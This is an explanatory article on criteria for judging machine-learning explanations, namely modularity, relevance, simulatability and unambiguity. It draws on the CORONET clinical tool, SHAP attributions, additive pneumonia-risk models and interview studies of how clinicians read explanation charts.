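# Modularity, relevance, simulatability and unambiguity as criteria for judging explanations of machine-learning outputs

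## The four criteria and where they come from

Modularity, relevance, simulatability and unambiguity are criteria for judging explanations of a machine-learning model's output. For example, a model might estimate how likely a borrower is to default or how ill a patient will become, and the loan officer or doctor would see an explanation beside the estimate. Researchers proposed the criteria in separate papers for different purposes, and a group based mainly at the University of Manchester later used all four to assess a hospital tool called CORONET.

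CORONET helps clinicians decide whether to admit a cancer patient who has COVID-19. Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) describe its output in *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*. The clinician first sees a score from 0 to 3 on a coloured bar. The tool recommends discharge below 1.0 and admission above 1.0, and a score above 2.3 suggests a high risk of severe illness. A scatter plot then shows the patient among the earlier patients whose records went into the model. Finally, a bar chart shows the patient's characteristics. The length of each bar shows how much that characteristic contributed to the score, and the colour shows whether it pushed towards admission or discharge.

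Suppose the longest bar belongs to albumin, a blood protein, and points towards admission. To judge whether the chart is a good explanation, the clinician might ask whether the albumin bar means anything without the bars around it (modularity) and whether it helps with the decision in front of her (relevance). She might also ask whether she could now work out what score the tool would give a different patient (simulatability), and whether the explanation gives one definite reason for how the model treats patients of this kind (unambiguity). A chart could meet several of these criteria and still be wrong about the model. Whether it matches what the model does is a separate property, called fidelity.

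### Basic terms

CORONET's model is a random forest, a collection of more than a hundred decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to the model's inputs, called features, such as age or albumin level, to produce a number, and the forest averages these numbers. No clinician could follow that calculation, so the forest is a black-box model. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, uses the term both for functions too complicated for any human to comprehend and for functions that are proprietary. Even a simple credit formula is a black box to the applicant if the lender will not disclose it.

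A post hoc explanation is extracted from a model after training. The alternative is a model simple enough to read directly. A local explanation covers one output, as CORONET's bar chart does, while a global explanation covers the model's behaviour over all inputs. Many post hoc explanations are surrogates, which are simpler models that developers fit to the black box's outputs and show to users in its place. Rudin thinks "explanation" now most commonly means a surrogate, and considers the word misleading.

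CORONET's bars come from SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP takes the difference between a model's prediction for one case and its average prediction, and divides it among the features, giving each a positive or negative share. A feature's share is the change in the expected prediction when one learns that feature's value, averaged over every order in which one could learn the features' values.

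### Accuracy, relevance and readable models

Three of the four criteria come from Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Definitions, methods, and applications in interpretable machine learning*. By then researchers were calling heatmaps, equations and sentences "interpretations", and the article proposed a common vocabulary for comparing them, along with three requirements for any interpretation.

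Predictive accuracy concerns how well the model approximates the relationships in the data. If the approximation is poor, anything extracted from the model will be a poor guide to those relationships. An average score can hide this problem, since a model that does well on patients from one hospital may do badly on patients from another, and its errors may be concentrated in one class of patient.

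Descriptive accuracy is the degree to which an interpretation method objectively captures what the model has learned. A chart with high descriptive accuracy can still mislead a doctor about medicine if the model it describes is bad.

The third requirement is relevancy. An interpretation is relevant if it "provides insight for a particular audience into a chosen domain problem". Murdoch and colleagues give an example from genomics, where a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may each want a different interpretation of the same model, all consistent with one another. Calling a chart relevant therefore requires naming a user and a task.

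Simulatability and modularity sit one level down. They are properties that a developer can build into a model so that people can describe it accurately. Murdoch and colleagues list three such types of model:

- A sparse model has few non-zero parameters, so an analyst can read the size and direction of each one, provided that they stay stable under small changes in the data.
- A simulatable model is one whose entire decision process the intended user can reason through, from an arbitrary input to the output.
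- A modular model is one in which a person can interpret a meaningful portion of the prediction process independently.

Sparsity is not in the later list of four, but simulatability partly depends on it, since a person can usually simulate a model only when it has few features and the underlying relationship is simple. All three types may reduce predictive accuracy, because a simpler model may fit complicated data less well. A post hoc explanation does not affect predictive accuracy, because the model already exists and its predictions stay the same. It can improve only descriptive accuracy and relevance. The framework therefore applies modularity and simulatability to the choice of a model, not to post hoc charts.

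Medical writers adopted the framework. *Ideal algorithms in healthcare* recommends it for explaining clinical algorithms and keeps the original sense of relevance. *Two-step pragmatic subgroup discovery for heterogeneous treatment effects analyses* restates relevance as describing results in a way that decision-makers can reasonably understand. This is a different and arguably easier requirement, since a clinician may understand a chart that has no bearing on whether to admit the patient.

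### The older vocabulary

The term simulatability was already in use in 2016. In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) criticized papers for calling models interpretable without saying what they meant, and offered narrower terms. He distinguished transparency from post hoc explanation and divided transparency into three levels. Simulatability applies to the whole model. In the strict version, a person should be able to take the input and the parameters and step through every calculation in reasonable time. Decomposability applies to the model's parts and requires each input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. Lipton connected it with what Lou and colleagues had called intelligibility in 2012. Algorithmic transparency applies to the training procedure, for example whether one can prove that it will arrive at a unique solution.

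Modularity is similar to decomposability but easier to satisfy. Decomposability, as Lipton defines it, requires every part of the model to be understandable, including the inputs, so a model with anonymous or heavily engineered features fails. Modularity, as Murdoch and colleagues define it, requires this of only a meaningful portion of the model. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018) equates decomposability with an understanding of the model "on a modular level".

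Simulatability may be a stricter criterion than modularity. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues (2019), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, nest Lipton's levels, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent. If that is right, a simulatable model needs no separate test for modularity. The preprint of the 2019 framework, *Interpretable machine learning* (Murdoch, Singh and colleagues, 2019), suggests a similar ranking when it says that modular models are not as easy to understand as sparse or simulatable ones.

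*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) still sorts models by all three of Lipton's terms, and limits the depth of its decision trees to keep them simulatable.

### One definite reason, and a way to count it

Predictive accuracy is easy to measure, but Murdoch and colleagues acknowledged in the preprint that they saw no consensus on how to measure the other two parts of their framework. They noted that researchers often resorted to showing a few hand-picked interpretations that looked reasonable. The fourth criterion, unambiguity, came from people who had started instead with quantities that a computer could optimise.

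Unambiguity was a response to a defect in an earlier proposal by Ribeiro and colleagues, which explained a black box's overall behaviour with a collection of simple local models, each fitted around one representative case. In *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2017) objected that this left unclear which local model applied to which part of the range of inputs. A doctor with a new patient, for example, would have several explanations and no rule for choosing among them. Lakkaraju and colleagues therefore asked for a single, deterministic rationale for every case in the data.

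In *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models*, Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues (2019) developed the idea into a method called MUSE. It takes a classifier that assigns labels such as "depressed" or "healthy" and builds a global surrogate for it from two levels of if-then rules. An outer condition picks out a group of patients, and the inner rules give the labels that the classifier assigns within that group. A doctor who cares about exercise and smoking can name those two features, and the method will use them to define the groups.

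Three aims guide the construction:

- Fidelity means that the rules mimic the black box. The measure is the number of cases in which the rules and the black box give different labels.
- Unambiguity means that the explanation provides unique, deterministic rationales for the model's behaviour in the various parts of the range of inputs. Two counts stand in for it, one of overlaps between rules and one of the cases that at least one rule covers.
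- Interpretability means that people can easily understand and reason about the explanation. The measures are all of complexity, such as the number of rules and the number of conditions in them.

The algorithm looks for the set of rules with the highest weighted sum of five terms, two for complexity, two for unambiguity and one for fidelity. Fixed limits apply to the number of rules, the length of the longest condition and the number of groups. Users set the weights themselves or select them by cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out data). The weights matter because a longer list of rules can match the black box more closely but is harder to read.

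Lakkaraju and colleagues thus use "interpretability" much more narrowly than Murdoch and colleagues, who use it for the whole enterprise of extracting relevant knowledge from a model. Lakkaraju and colleagues use it to mean low complexity, which is one of their three aims. The boundaries between those aims also vary. In *How do I fool you?* (2019), Lakkaraju and Bastani count unambiguity as part of interpretability and want most cases to match only one rule each.

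Fidelity and descriptive accuracy are also closely related but distinct. *Achieving descriptive accuracy in explanations via argumentation* links descriptive accuracy to the model's inner workings and fidelity to its input-output behaviour. A surrogate that reproduced every label through a completely different process would have perfect fidelity by the MUSE count, but its descriptive accuracy would be open to doubt.

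### A model, an explanation or a screen

The four criteria are defined for different kinds of objects, and the CORONET assessment applied them to objects other than those in their definitions.

| Criterion | Object in the original definition | Object in the CORONET assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity | A model | The components of the screen, down to a single bar |
| Relevance | An interpretation, for a given audience and problem | The screen, for clinicians deciding on admission |
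| Simulatability | A model, for its intended user | The random forest behind the screen |
| Unambiguity | A global surrogate made of rules | The local explanations on the screen |

Wysocki and colleagues concluded that CORONET's output delivers modularity and relevance but lacks simulatability and unambiguity. To interpret this conclusion correctly, readers need to distinguish the model, the explanation and the display. The model is the random forest, the explanation is the list of SHAP values for one patient, and the display is the sorted and coloured bar chart, which user-experience designers and oncologists chose over several other layouts. A different layout would have changed only the display.

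Modularity has changed the most of the four criteria, from a property of the model to a property of the display. A clinician can read each bar on the chart without the others, but she can't tell from this whether the forest handles albumin separately from age. Forests generally don't handle features separately, because their trees split on one feature after another along the same path.

Wysocki and colleagues say the output lacks simulatability, but the reason they give is the number of trees in the forest, which is a property of the model. The criterion has therefore shifted less from models to outputs than it seems. Applying it to the display would require an experiment in which clinicians study some charts and then try to predict a new patient's score.

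Unambiguity fits the bar chart least well, because its definition was written for a surrogate that covers the whole range of inputs, and the chart covers only one patient. The chart is quite definite in a narrower sense. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, only one additive division of a prediction among the features satisfies three conditions they set out. This determines the bars for this patient but not how the model behaves with others.

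The word "interpretation" adds to the difficulty because papers use it differently. Murdoch and colleagues use it for what is extracted from the model. Wysocki and colleagues use it for the process by which an expert, such as a clinician, comes to understand an explanation. *What is Interpretability?* defines it as something done to an explanation to make it easier to understand.

The four criteria do not include fidelity, which is how accurately an explanation describes the model. Wysocki and colleagues treat this descriptive accuracy as a separate matter, which the developers checked while building the model. They deliberately left the results off the screen, arguing that the extra mental load would reduce the benefit of the information. A clinician looking at the bar for albumin therefore cannot check whether it matches how the random forest used albumin.

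## Modularity, or reading one part at a time

The standard example of a modular model is the generalized additive model, which computes a separate contribution from each feature and adds them up. Murdoch and colleagues illustrate their definition with an additive model that predicts deaths from pneumonia. Its developers read its parts one by one and found several that might have endangered patients.

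### Additive models

The pneumonia model has terms for single features and for pairs of features:

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_j f_j(x_j) + \sum_{j<k} f_{jk}(x_j, x_k)$$

Here *p* is the predicted probability of death. The left-hand side is the log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of death to the probability of survival. The contributions add up on this scale. β₀ is a constant, each *f<sub>j</sub>* is a curve over one feature, and each *f<sub>jk</sub>* is a surface over two features, which developers usually draw as a heat map.

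Without the pairwise terms, age affects the prediction only through the age curve. That curve has no other input, so two patients aged 85 receive the same contribution from age, whatever their blood pressure or medical history. A doctor can then learn what the model does with age from one graph.

This independence holds for the score but not for the probability. One extra point on the log-odds scale raises a patient's risk of death from 10% to about 23%, or from 50% to about 73%. A doctor can see from the curve how far a feature moves the score, but she needs the rest of the score to know how much the patient's risk changes.

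To keep the terms separable, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015), in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, also shifted every curve and heat map so that it averages zero over the training patients. A value above zero then means a higher risk than the baseline, and a developer can delete a term without biasing the predictions overall.

### The pneumonia study

In the mid-1990s a project at several institutions tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. Neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. (AUC is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen patient who died above a randomly chosen survivor.) The investigators still decided not to use the networks on patients.

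Their reason came from a less accurate method that produced readable if-then rules. According to one rule, a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than average. A North Carolina Medical Journal article on Caruana's work adds that people with asthma were more likely to seek care early. But a tool that relied on this pattern to decide admissions would have sent home the patients whom intensive care had been protecting.

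The investigators assumed that the neural networks had picked up the same pattern. They knew several ways to correct it, such as retraining without the asthma patients, but they worried about patterns they had not found. Perhaps pregnant women also received prompt treatment, and the networks rated them as low-risk too. The investigators chose logistic regression instead, which has one weight per feature. It had also given asthma a protective weight, but they could simply change that weight.

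Two decades later Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the same datasets. The dataset covers 14,199 patients, of whom 1,542 died, and has 46 features, including age, heart rate, blood tests and chest X-ray findings. The model consists of 46 curves and 10 heat maps, each for a pair of features. The fitting procedure selected these pairs from 1,035 candidates. On the 4,352 test patients the model's AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The differences are small, but making the model readable did not reduce its accuracy here.

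The asthma graph again showed a lower risk for patients with asthma. A reader could see this without looking at the other 55 graphs, and the developers could repair the model by deleting the graph or redrawing it so that asthma raises the risk. But the graph contains nothing about intensive care, so someone had to know how hospitals treat asthma to recognise the danger.

Caruana and colleagues had known about asthma since the 1990s, so the other graphs are better evidence for the value of reading parts separately. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appeared to lower the risk, and the researchers suspected the same cause. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the old rule learner had produced no rule about chest pain, so nobody had noticed the problem. The heart-rate graph was flat between 40 and 120 beats per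 minute, and when the researchers checked the data, they found no patients in that range. Whoever prepared the data had apparently entered every normal heart rate as zero.

In this demonstration, the people who developed the method read the graphs themselves. They did not test whether a hospital doctor given the same 56 graphs would find the same problems.

### Interactions

The pairwise terms improve the model's fit but weaken its modularity. One heat map in the pneumonia model combines age with cancer. Among patients with cancer, the predicted risk is highest for the youngest, while among those without cancer it rises with age. A doctor who reads only the age curve will therefore misjudge the risk the model assigns to young patients with cancer.

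According to *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), when a model includes interactions between features, a prediction no longer divides into one contribution per feature, because each interaction belongs to two features jointly. The paper also notes that no single graph shows a feature's whole effect, because part of it is in the feature's curve and part is in one or more heat maps.

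SHAP seems to solve this, since it produces one number per feature for any model. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, give the formula for the contribution of feature *i*:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[f_x(S \cup \{i\}) - f_x(S)\bigr]$$

*N* is the set of all *M* features, and *S* is any subset without feature *i*. The term *f<sub>x</sub>*(*S*) is the expected output given only the values of the features in *S*. The bracket is the change in expected output from also learning the value of feature *i*, and the fraction is the proportion of all feature orderings in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*.

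An invented model with two yes/no features, low oxygen and diabetes, shows how the formula treats an interaction. The model's score is 0 for a patient with neither, 10 for low oxygen alone, 0 for diabetes alone and 30 for both. The baseline is the patient with neither, so an unknown feature counts as "no".

For a patient with both conditions, the two possible orderings each have a weight of one half. If low oxygen comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 10, and diabetes then adds 20. If diabetes comes first, it adds nothing, and low oxygen then adds 30. Low oxygen therefore gets the average of 10 and 30, which is 20, and diabetes gets the average of 20 and 0, which is 10.

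| Patient | Score | Bar for low oxygen | Bar for diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Low oxygen only | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Diabetes only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both | 30 | 20 | 10 |

The diabetes bar is 10 for one patient and 0 for another, although both have diabetes. A clinician who concluded from the first chart that diabetes adds 10 points would be wrong about the second patient. The clinician could also be wrong about the first patient, whose score would fall by 20 if she did not have diabetes and by 30 if her oxygen were normal. The SHAP calculation is correct, because the bars add up to 30 as they should. But each bar is a share of one patient's score, not the effect of a condition in general.

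*Shapley Sets* (2023) gives a similar example, in which the output is *X*₁ + 2*X*₂*X*₃, the features are independent with an average of zero, and the patient has the value 1 on all three. SHAP gives the three features equal contributions, although changing *X*₂ or *X*₃ would move the output twice as far as changing *X*₁.

People may still find this division natural. Lundberg and colleagues showed 34 online participants a small decision tree in which fever and cough together raised a patient's risk from 20 to 80, and asked them to divide the 60 points between the symptoms. The most common choice was an equal split, which SHAP also produces. However, the participants were dividing credit for one patient and did not have to predict how fever would affect a patient without a cough.

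*Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026), a clinical guide, advises researchers not to use SHAP bars to show the general relationship between a variable and predicted risk. It recommends partial dependence plots, which show the model's average output as one feature changes. But an average can misrepresent individual patients. Averaging over patients with and without low oxygen would give diabetes a moderate effect that applies to neither group. The SHAP formula includes interactions between features and divides them among the bars, where a reader cannot see them, so the guide is wrong to say that SHAP assumes features contribute independently.

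### Correlated features

Correlation between features makes single parts of a model hard to read, even when the model has no interactions. Bosschieter, França and colleagues (2025), in *The Most Important Features in Generalized Additive Models Might Be Groups of Features*, gave an additive model two identical copies of one feature. Their software splits a shared signal evenly, so each copy's curve showed half the effect. Other software may assign the whole effect to one copy.

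A reader who sees only one of the half-height curves will underestimate how much the model relies on the underlying quantity. The curve correctly describes the calculation, but its height depends on which other features the developers included. Caruana and colleagues acknowledge that some of their own graphs would change if they added or removed features and retrained the model.

This matters when repairing a model. If the developers had dropped asthma from the pneumonia data before training, related features such as wheezing or chronic lung disease could have taken over part of its effect, and nobody would have known to check those features. This is presumably why Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, recommends keeping suspect features in the model during training and editing their terms afterwards.

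SHAP's result also depends on how the method handles a feature whose value is treated as unknown, as *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) points out. Suppose a model uses albumin and ignores a second blood test that always moves in step with it. One version of SHAP estimates unknown values from the known ones. Learning the second test then reveals the albumin level, so each test gets half the credit. Another version fills in unknown values at random from other patients, and albumin gets all the credit.

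*Beyond Binary Cutoffs*, a study of patients with suspected urinary stones, preferred to fill in values from other patients so that a feature would not get credit merely because it correlates with other features. This suits a reader who wants to know which inputs the model uses, but it can create combinations of values that no real patient has.

The procedure in that study has a different problem. It replaces one feature at a time and keeps the others at the patient's values. For the patient with low oxygen and diabetes, this would give contributions of 30 and 20, which total 50, although the score is 30. The contributions would add up to the prediction, as stated in the study, only if the model had no interactions.

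### The model, the explanation and the layout

One can test a model's modularity by changing a single feature from one fixed value to another for many patients and checking whether the score always changes by the same amount. An additive model without pairwise terms passes this test, and a random forest such as CORONET's generally fails.

An explanation is modular if a reader can correctly understand one of its statements without the others. Whether a SHAP bar meets this criterion depends on how the reader interprets it. She can correctly read a bar by itself as "Diabetes accounts for 10 of this patient's 30 points." To read it as "Diabetes adds 10 points," she would also need to know what else the patient has, because that affects how much diabetes adds.

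A screen layout is modular if its visual elements are separate and have their own labels. *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (2025) compares two common ways to plot the same SHAP values. A waterfall plot gives each feature its own bar, while a force plot joins all the contributions into one long bar with red and blue sections. The waterfall plot is easier to read one feature at a time, but both plots show the same numbers, which contain the same interactions between features.

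### Showing, separating and grouping

Developers can plot interactions, as the heat maps in the pneumonia model do. Each heat map is readable in the sense that its two axes and its colours have a plain meaning, but readers may still find such displays hard to understand. *FINCH* (2025), which presents a tool for visualizing interactions among several features, reports that every participant struggled with its display of interaction effects, and only three eventually felt that they understood it. All of them had considerable experience in machine learning.

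Another option is to separate the interaction from each feature's main effect, which is what the feature does alone. Lundberg and colleagues extended SHAP to do this. In the diabetes example, the interaction is the score with both conditions, minus the scores with each condition alone, plus the baseline score: 30 − 10 − 0 + 0 = 20. SHAP had included half of this in each bar. Removing those halves leaves main effects of 10 for low oxygen and 0 for diabetes.

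These main effects do carry over to patients who have only one of the conditions, and the interaction of 20 applies only to patients with both. However, the method handles only pairs, so it still divides an effect that requires three features at once among the pairs and the main effects. Bosschieter and colleagues describe a comparable step for additive models, called purification, which ensures that a heat map contains only what the single-feature curves cannot represent.

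*Interpretability-by-Design* proposes replacing the heat maps with several curves for the same feature, each for a different condition. Diabetes would have one curve for patients with normal oxygen, showing that it adds nothing, and another for patients with low oxygen, showing that it adds 20. In the paper's example, a model of bicycle rentals, 8 am adds 246 rentals on a working day and subtracts 122 on a day off. A reader can use either number without a heat map if she knows whether it is a working day.

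The paper tested this in an online study with 25 people, who ranged from novices to experts in machine learning. They answered only 54% of the questions correctly with the conditional curves and 34% with a main curve and heat maps. The researchers did not balance the order of the two formats, so practice may explain some of the difference. A leading model with heat maps predicted more accurately than the model with conditional curves on 8 of the 14 datasets with numerical outcomes and on 3 of the 10 with categories.

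Finally, developers can group features that belong together and report one contribution for the group. *Shapley Sets* does this for features that interact. In the diabetes example, the two conditions would form one group with a contribution of 30, leaving no interaction to divide between them.

Grouping also helps with correlation. Bosschieter and colleagues add up the contributions of a group's members for each patient, ignore the sign of the total, and average the result over all patients:

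$$I_G = \frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{t \in T}\bigl|f_{i_1}(t_{i_1}) + \dots + f_{i_k}(t_{i_k})\bigr|$$

*T* is the set of training patients and *G* is a group of *k* features. The formula was applied to data on 105,336 hip-replacement patients in Pennsylvania, 0.3% of whom died within 90 days. Neighbourhood characteristics such as median income, education and the share of residents without insurance seemed unimportant when considered individually. As a group, they were about eight times as important to the model as race, and more important than age and sex combined. Comparing a group of variables with single ones favours the group if it contains more information. But a doctor reading the features separately would have had no reason to think that the neighbourhood mattered much.

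The same thing happened with a model of depressive symptoms in 521 adolescents. Life events and trauma formed the most important group of features, although only five of them were among the top 20. The group contained twelve closely related counts of life events, sorted by whether the events were chronic, controllable and positive or negative, and the model spread the signal across these counts.

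### Cognitive chunks

Groups also reduce the number of things a reader has to keep in mind. A cognitive chunk is information that a person takes in as one item, and its size depends on what the person knows. A kidney specialist may read a high urea level and a high creatinine level as one fact, that the kidneys are working poorly, while a patient sees two unfamiliar numbers. The number of bars on a chart is only a rough measure of how much a reader has to take in.

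Caruana and colleagues had this problem with a second model, which predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days of discharge. It has 3,956 features and more than 4,000 terms. Each term's graph is as readable as the ones in the pneumonia model, but no doctor will read them all, so the researchers sorted the terms for each patient by how much they added to the risk and showed the top six.

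For one patient with a predicted risk of 93%, the top four terms were the numbers of inpatient stays ever and in the last 12, six and three months. A doctor would probably read all four as the single fact that this patient is often in hospital. Their contributions sum to about 1.1, which roughly triples the odds of readmission. If they had been shown as one item, the list of six would have had room for three more terms.

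For models with fewer than about 50 terms, Caruana and colleagues advise presenting the terms in the order experts already know rather than sorting them by importance, because experts are used to seeing features in logical groups. In the pneumonia data, these groups were the patient's history, physical examination, laboratory tests and X-ray.

*CHiRPE* (2026) offers some evidence that clinicians prefer explanations with larger units. It concerns a system that analyses clinical text, for which an ordinary SHAP chart has one bar per word. Clinical experts rated charts showing the contributions of whole symptoms above the word-level charts, and rated symptom charts with a short written summary highest. These ratings measure how interpretable the charts seemed. Simulatability experiments are needed to test whether smaller explanations help people predict a model's output.

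A group can also conceal something the doctor needs. If one laboratory result adds 0.4 to the score and another subtracts 0.4, their group shows zero, and the patient's blood tests appear unremarkable. Bosschieter and colleagues produced this effect in synthetic data, where a pair of correlated features with opposing effects came out as less important than either feature alone. A screen that shows groups should therefore let the reader open them to see each feature's contribution.

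### How clinicians read contribution charts

Clinicians tend to like SHAP charts, even when they are unsure what the bars measure. For *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, Haas, Högemann and Thomas (2026) interviewed 12 cardiologists, two heart-failure nurses and an internist in Germany about a prototype that warns of worsening heart failure. Each saw three explanations of the same prediction: a SHAP bar chart, a table of changes that would have altered the prediction, and an if-then rule. Twelve of the 15 ranked the SHAP chart first, and many praised its bars and colours for giving a quick overview.

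Yet in seven of the 15 interviews, the researchers recorded confusion about what the values meant. One cardiologist reported not knowing what a SHAP value was. A short explanation usually cleared this up, but the interviews measured the clinicians' impressions, not whether they could read the chart correctly. Ten participants said the chart agreed with their clinical reasoning, which may have made it seem clearer than it was.

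*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025), a study of prostate cancer, took more care over this by showing clinicians a video on how to read SHAP bar plots and then giving them ten questions to check that they understood the task. One question asked for the most important feature in the model's prediction for the patient on the screen, which a clinician can answer by finding the longest bar.

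Neither that question nor the interviews by Haas and colleagues, which all concerned the same patient, required anyone to apply one patient's bar to another patient. A test of modularity could show clinicians the chart for a patient with low oxygen and diabetes, then ask what diabetes contributes for a patient with normal oxygen. The correct answer is that they cannot tell from the chart.

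## Relevance to the user and the task

An explanation is relevant if it helps a particular reader with the problem that person has, so nobody can judge relevance from the explanation alone. A clinician may read every bar on a chart correctly and still learn nothing that helps her with the patient. Murdoch and colleagues contrast a doctor who must diagnose a single patient with an engineer who wants to know whether an image classifier discriminates by race.

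Suppose a doctor and an engineer use the same classifier, which detects skin cancer in photographs. The doctor needs to know which part of a photograph led to the result, so a heatmap over a mole may help her. The engineer needs to compare the results for patients with lighter and darker skin. Even a heatmap that describes the model perfectly may not help him, because one photograph can't show how results differ between groups.

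The same person can also need different information for different tasks. If the doctor later joins the committee that decides whether the hospital should buy the classifier, she will need to know which patients the developers trained it on and how often it misses a cancer.

The problem also affects which kind of accuracy matters most. Murdoch and colleagues note that descriptive accuracy can matter more than predictive accuracy in a fairness audit, since the auditor has to find out what the model does even if it predicts badly. A developer who uses an interpretation only to design better features can judge it by whether the predictions improve.

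### From a decision to a type of explanation

In *The need for the human-centred explanation for ML-based clinical decision support systems*, Jia, McDermid and colleagues (2023) advise designers to start by identifying who will receive an explanation and what it is for. They argue that explanations in clinical decision support should help clinicians accept correct recommendations and reject wrong ones.

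Liao, Pribić and colleagues (2021), in *Question-Driven Design Process for Explainable AI User Experiences*, set out a procedure for choosing explanations to suit a task. Designers agree on the task with users, collect the questions users would want the tool to answer, and ask why they want to know. They sort the questions into categories and, together with the engineers, choose a technique for each of the main ones. Finally, they check the design against the reasons users gave. The categories come from *Questioning the AI* (2020), a study in which Liao and colleagues interviewed 20 designers of AI products and compiled a bank of common user questions.

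In 2020 a company team tried the procedure on a tool that predicts events such as unplanned hospital admissions. Nine doctors and research nurses produced 54 questions, and the team prioritized four categories.

| Question | Participants who asked it | Example | What the team chose to show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why this prediction? | 9 | What are this person's main risk factors? | The patient's features, ranked by their contribution to the risk |
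| How could the risk be lower? | 6 | Can I adjust this patient's care? | Changes to features that would lower the prediction |
| What data did the model learn from? | 5 | Which medical conditions do those patients have? | The source, size, demographics and gaps of the training data |
| How well does it perform? | 4 | For which patients might it work worse? | The uncertainty of each prediction |

The last match is imperfect. The participants wanted to know where the model performs poorly, but the engineers doubted that general descriptions of its limits would be reliable, so they showed an error bar for each patient instead. A doctor cannot tell from one patient's error bar which groups of patients the model performs poorly on.

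*Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) suggests answering "What if?" questions with partial dependence plots or curves for individual cases. Only the individual curves suit a doctor asking about one patient, because a partial dependence plot averages over many.

People ask the same question for different reasons, so matching a technique to the question is not enough. Participants in the hospital project asked "why" to learn something new about the patient, to choose the next step, to decide whether the case deserved more time, or to check whether the prediction was reliable. A ranked list of risk factors may teach them something new about the patient without helping them choose the next step.

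The team's first design had a problem of this kind. It listed the features that, if changed, would lower the predicted risk most, and by how much. The list included past emergency visits and a mood disorder, which a doctor can't remove from a patient's record. One participant had warned that suggestions must be feasible: "I can't be like, calling everyone born in July." The engineers then blocked features that nobody can change, and medical experts helped the team link the others to practical steps, such as information about a vaccine for pneumonia risk and quitting programmes for smoking.

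The method depends on what users think of asking. Participants offered between three and twelve questions each, and the one who offered twelve had long experience of AI systems. Liao and colleagues suggest using the question bank as a checklist, which would help people who do not know what they could ask. The company kept the final system and the last round of user research confidential, so the case shows how a team found and repaired a gap but not whether the repaired screen helped anyone.

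### What clinicians say they need

In *What Clinicians Want*, Tonekaboni, Joshi and colleagues (2019) made an early attempt to ask clinicians directly. They interviewed ten clinicians at a children's hospital in Toronto, six from intensive care and four from the emergency department, for 45 to 60 minutes each. The intensive-care clinicians imagined an alarm for an imminent cardiac arrest in a patient they had not been worried about. The emergency clinicians imagined a patient who seemed well but whom a model had ranked as high-risk.

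The clinicians in the study by Tonekaboni and colleagues wanted to know which features led to a prediction, so that they could compare it with their own judgement. They also wanted a measure of certainty for each prediction, and those in intensive care wanted to see which recent change in the patient had raised the risk. Examples of similar past patients seemed useful for diagnosis but not for decisions that had to be made within minutes. The researchers likewise concluded that counterfactual explanations, which describe changes that would have altered the prediction, would only add to the mental load in intensive care. The participants already knew about machine learning in medicine and were reacting to hypothetical tools.

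Röber, Goedhart and Birbil (2024), in *Clinicians' Voice*, interviewed 11 clinicians in the Netherlands from fields including general practice, surgery and radiology. Each interview lasted about half an hour and covered three explanations of a toy example: a SHAP chart, a counterfactual and a model made of short rules. The clinicians tended to prefer the SHAP chart because they could take it in at a glance. But its simplicity made some of them suspicious, and one called it almost "not believable" for a complex decision. In five interviews, the clinicians brought up the model's background, such as its training data and validation, without being asked.

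Röber and colleagues concluded that feature-importance charts may suit quick decisions, while rules and counterfactuals are better for detailed analysis or audits. This fits the Toronto interviews, where the explanations clinicians would use also depended on time pressure.

The largest of these studies, *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians* (Brown, Oguss and colleagues, 2026), surveyed 39 nurses and physicians at two American academic medical centres. It tested explanations of a working model that predicted whether a ward patient would die or need intensive care within 24 hours. For each of five synthetic patients, participants listed the five features they thought most indicated high risk. They then saw three explanations in random order: a counterfactual, an if-then rule and an attribution chart, which scores each feature's contribution. After each explanation, they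 could revise their list, and they rated the explanation.

Attribution charts scored highest on every measure. Participants rated how far they agreed, on a scale from −2 to +2, that the explanation had increased their trust in the model. The averages were 0.54 for attribution, 0.37 for counterfactuals and 0.30 for rules. For understanding of the model, they were 0.74, 0.55 and 0.52. These differences are small for a five-point scale, and the differences in trust and understanding were no longer statistically significant when participants rated each type of explanation in general at the end of the survey.

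### Where the studies disagree

Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians in the United States, 78% of them nurses, about a model that predicts death in hospital from the text of admission notes. Fifteen preferred short written reasons, and twelve preferred highlighted words from LIME, a method that alters the words of a note and measures how the prediction changes. By contrast, the Dutch clinicians had favoured pictures over words, partly because pictures avoid language barriers.

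The studies may not contradict each other as much as their rankings suggest. Brown and colleagues did not offer participants written reasons, so participants could not have chosen them. The studies also used different inputs. A chart can summarise laboratory values, but a clinician still has to read a highlighted admission note.

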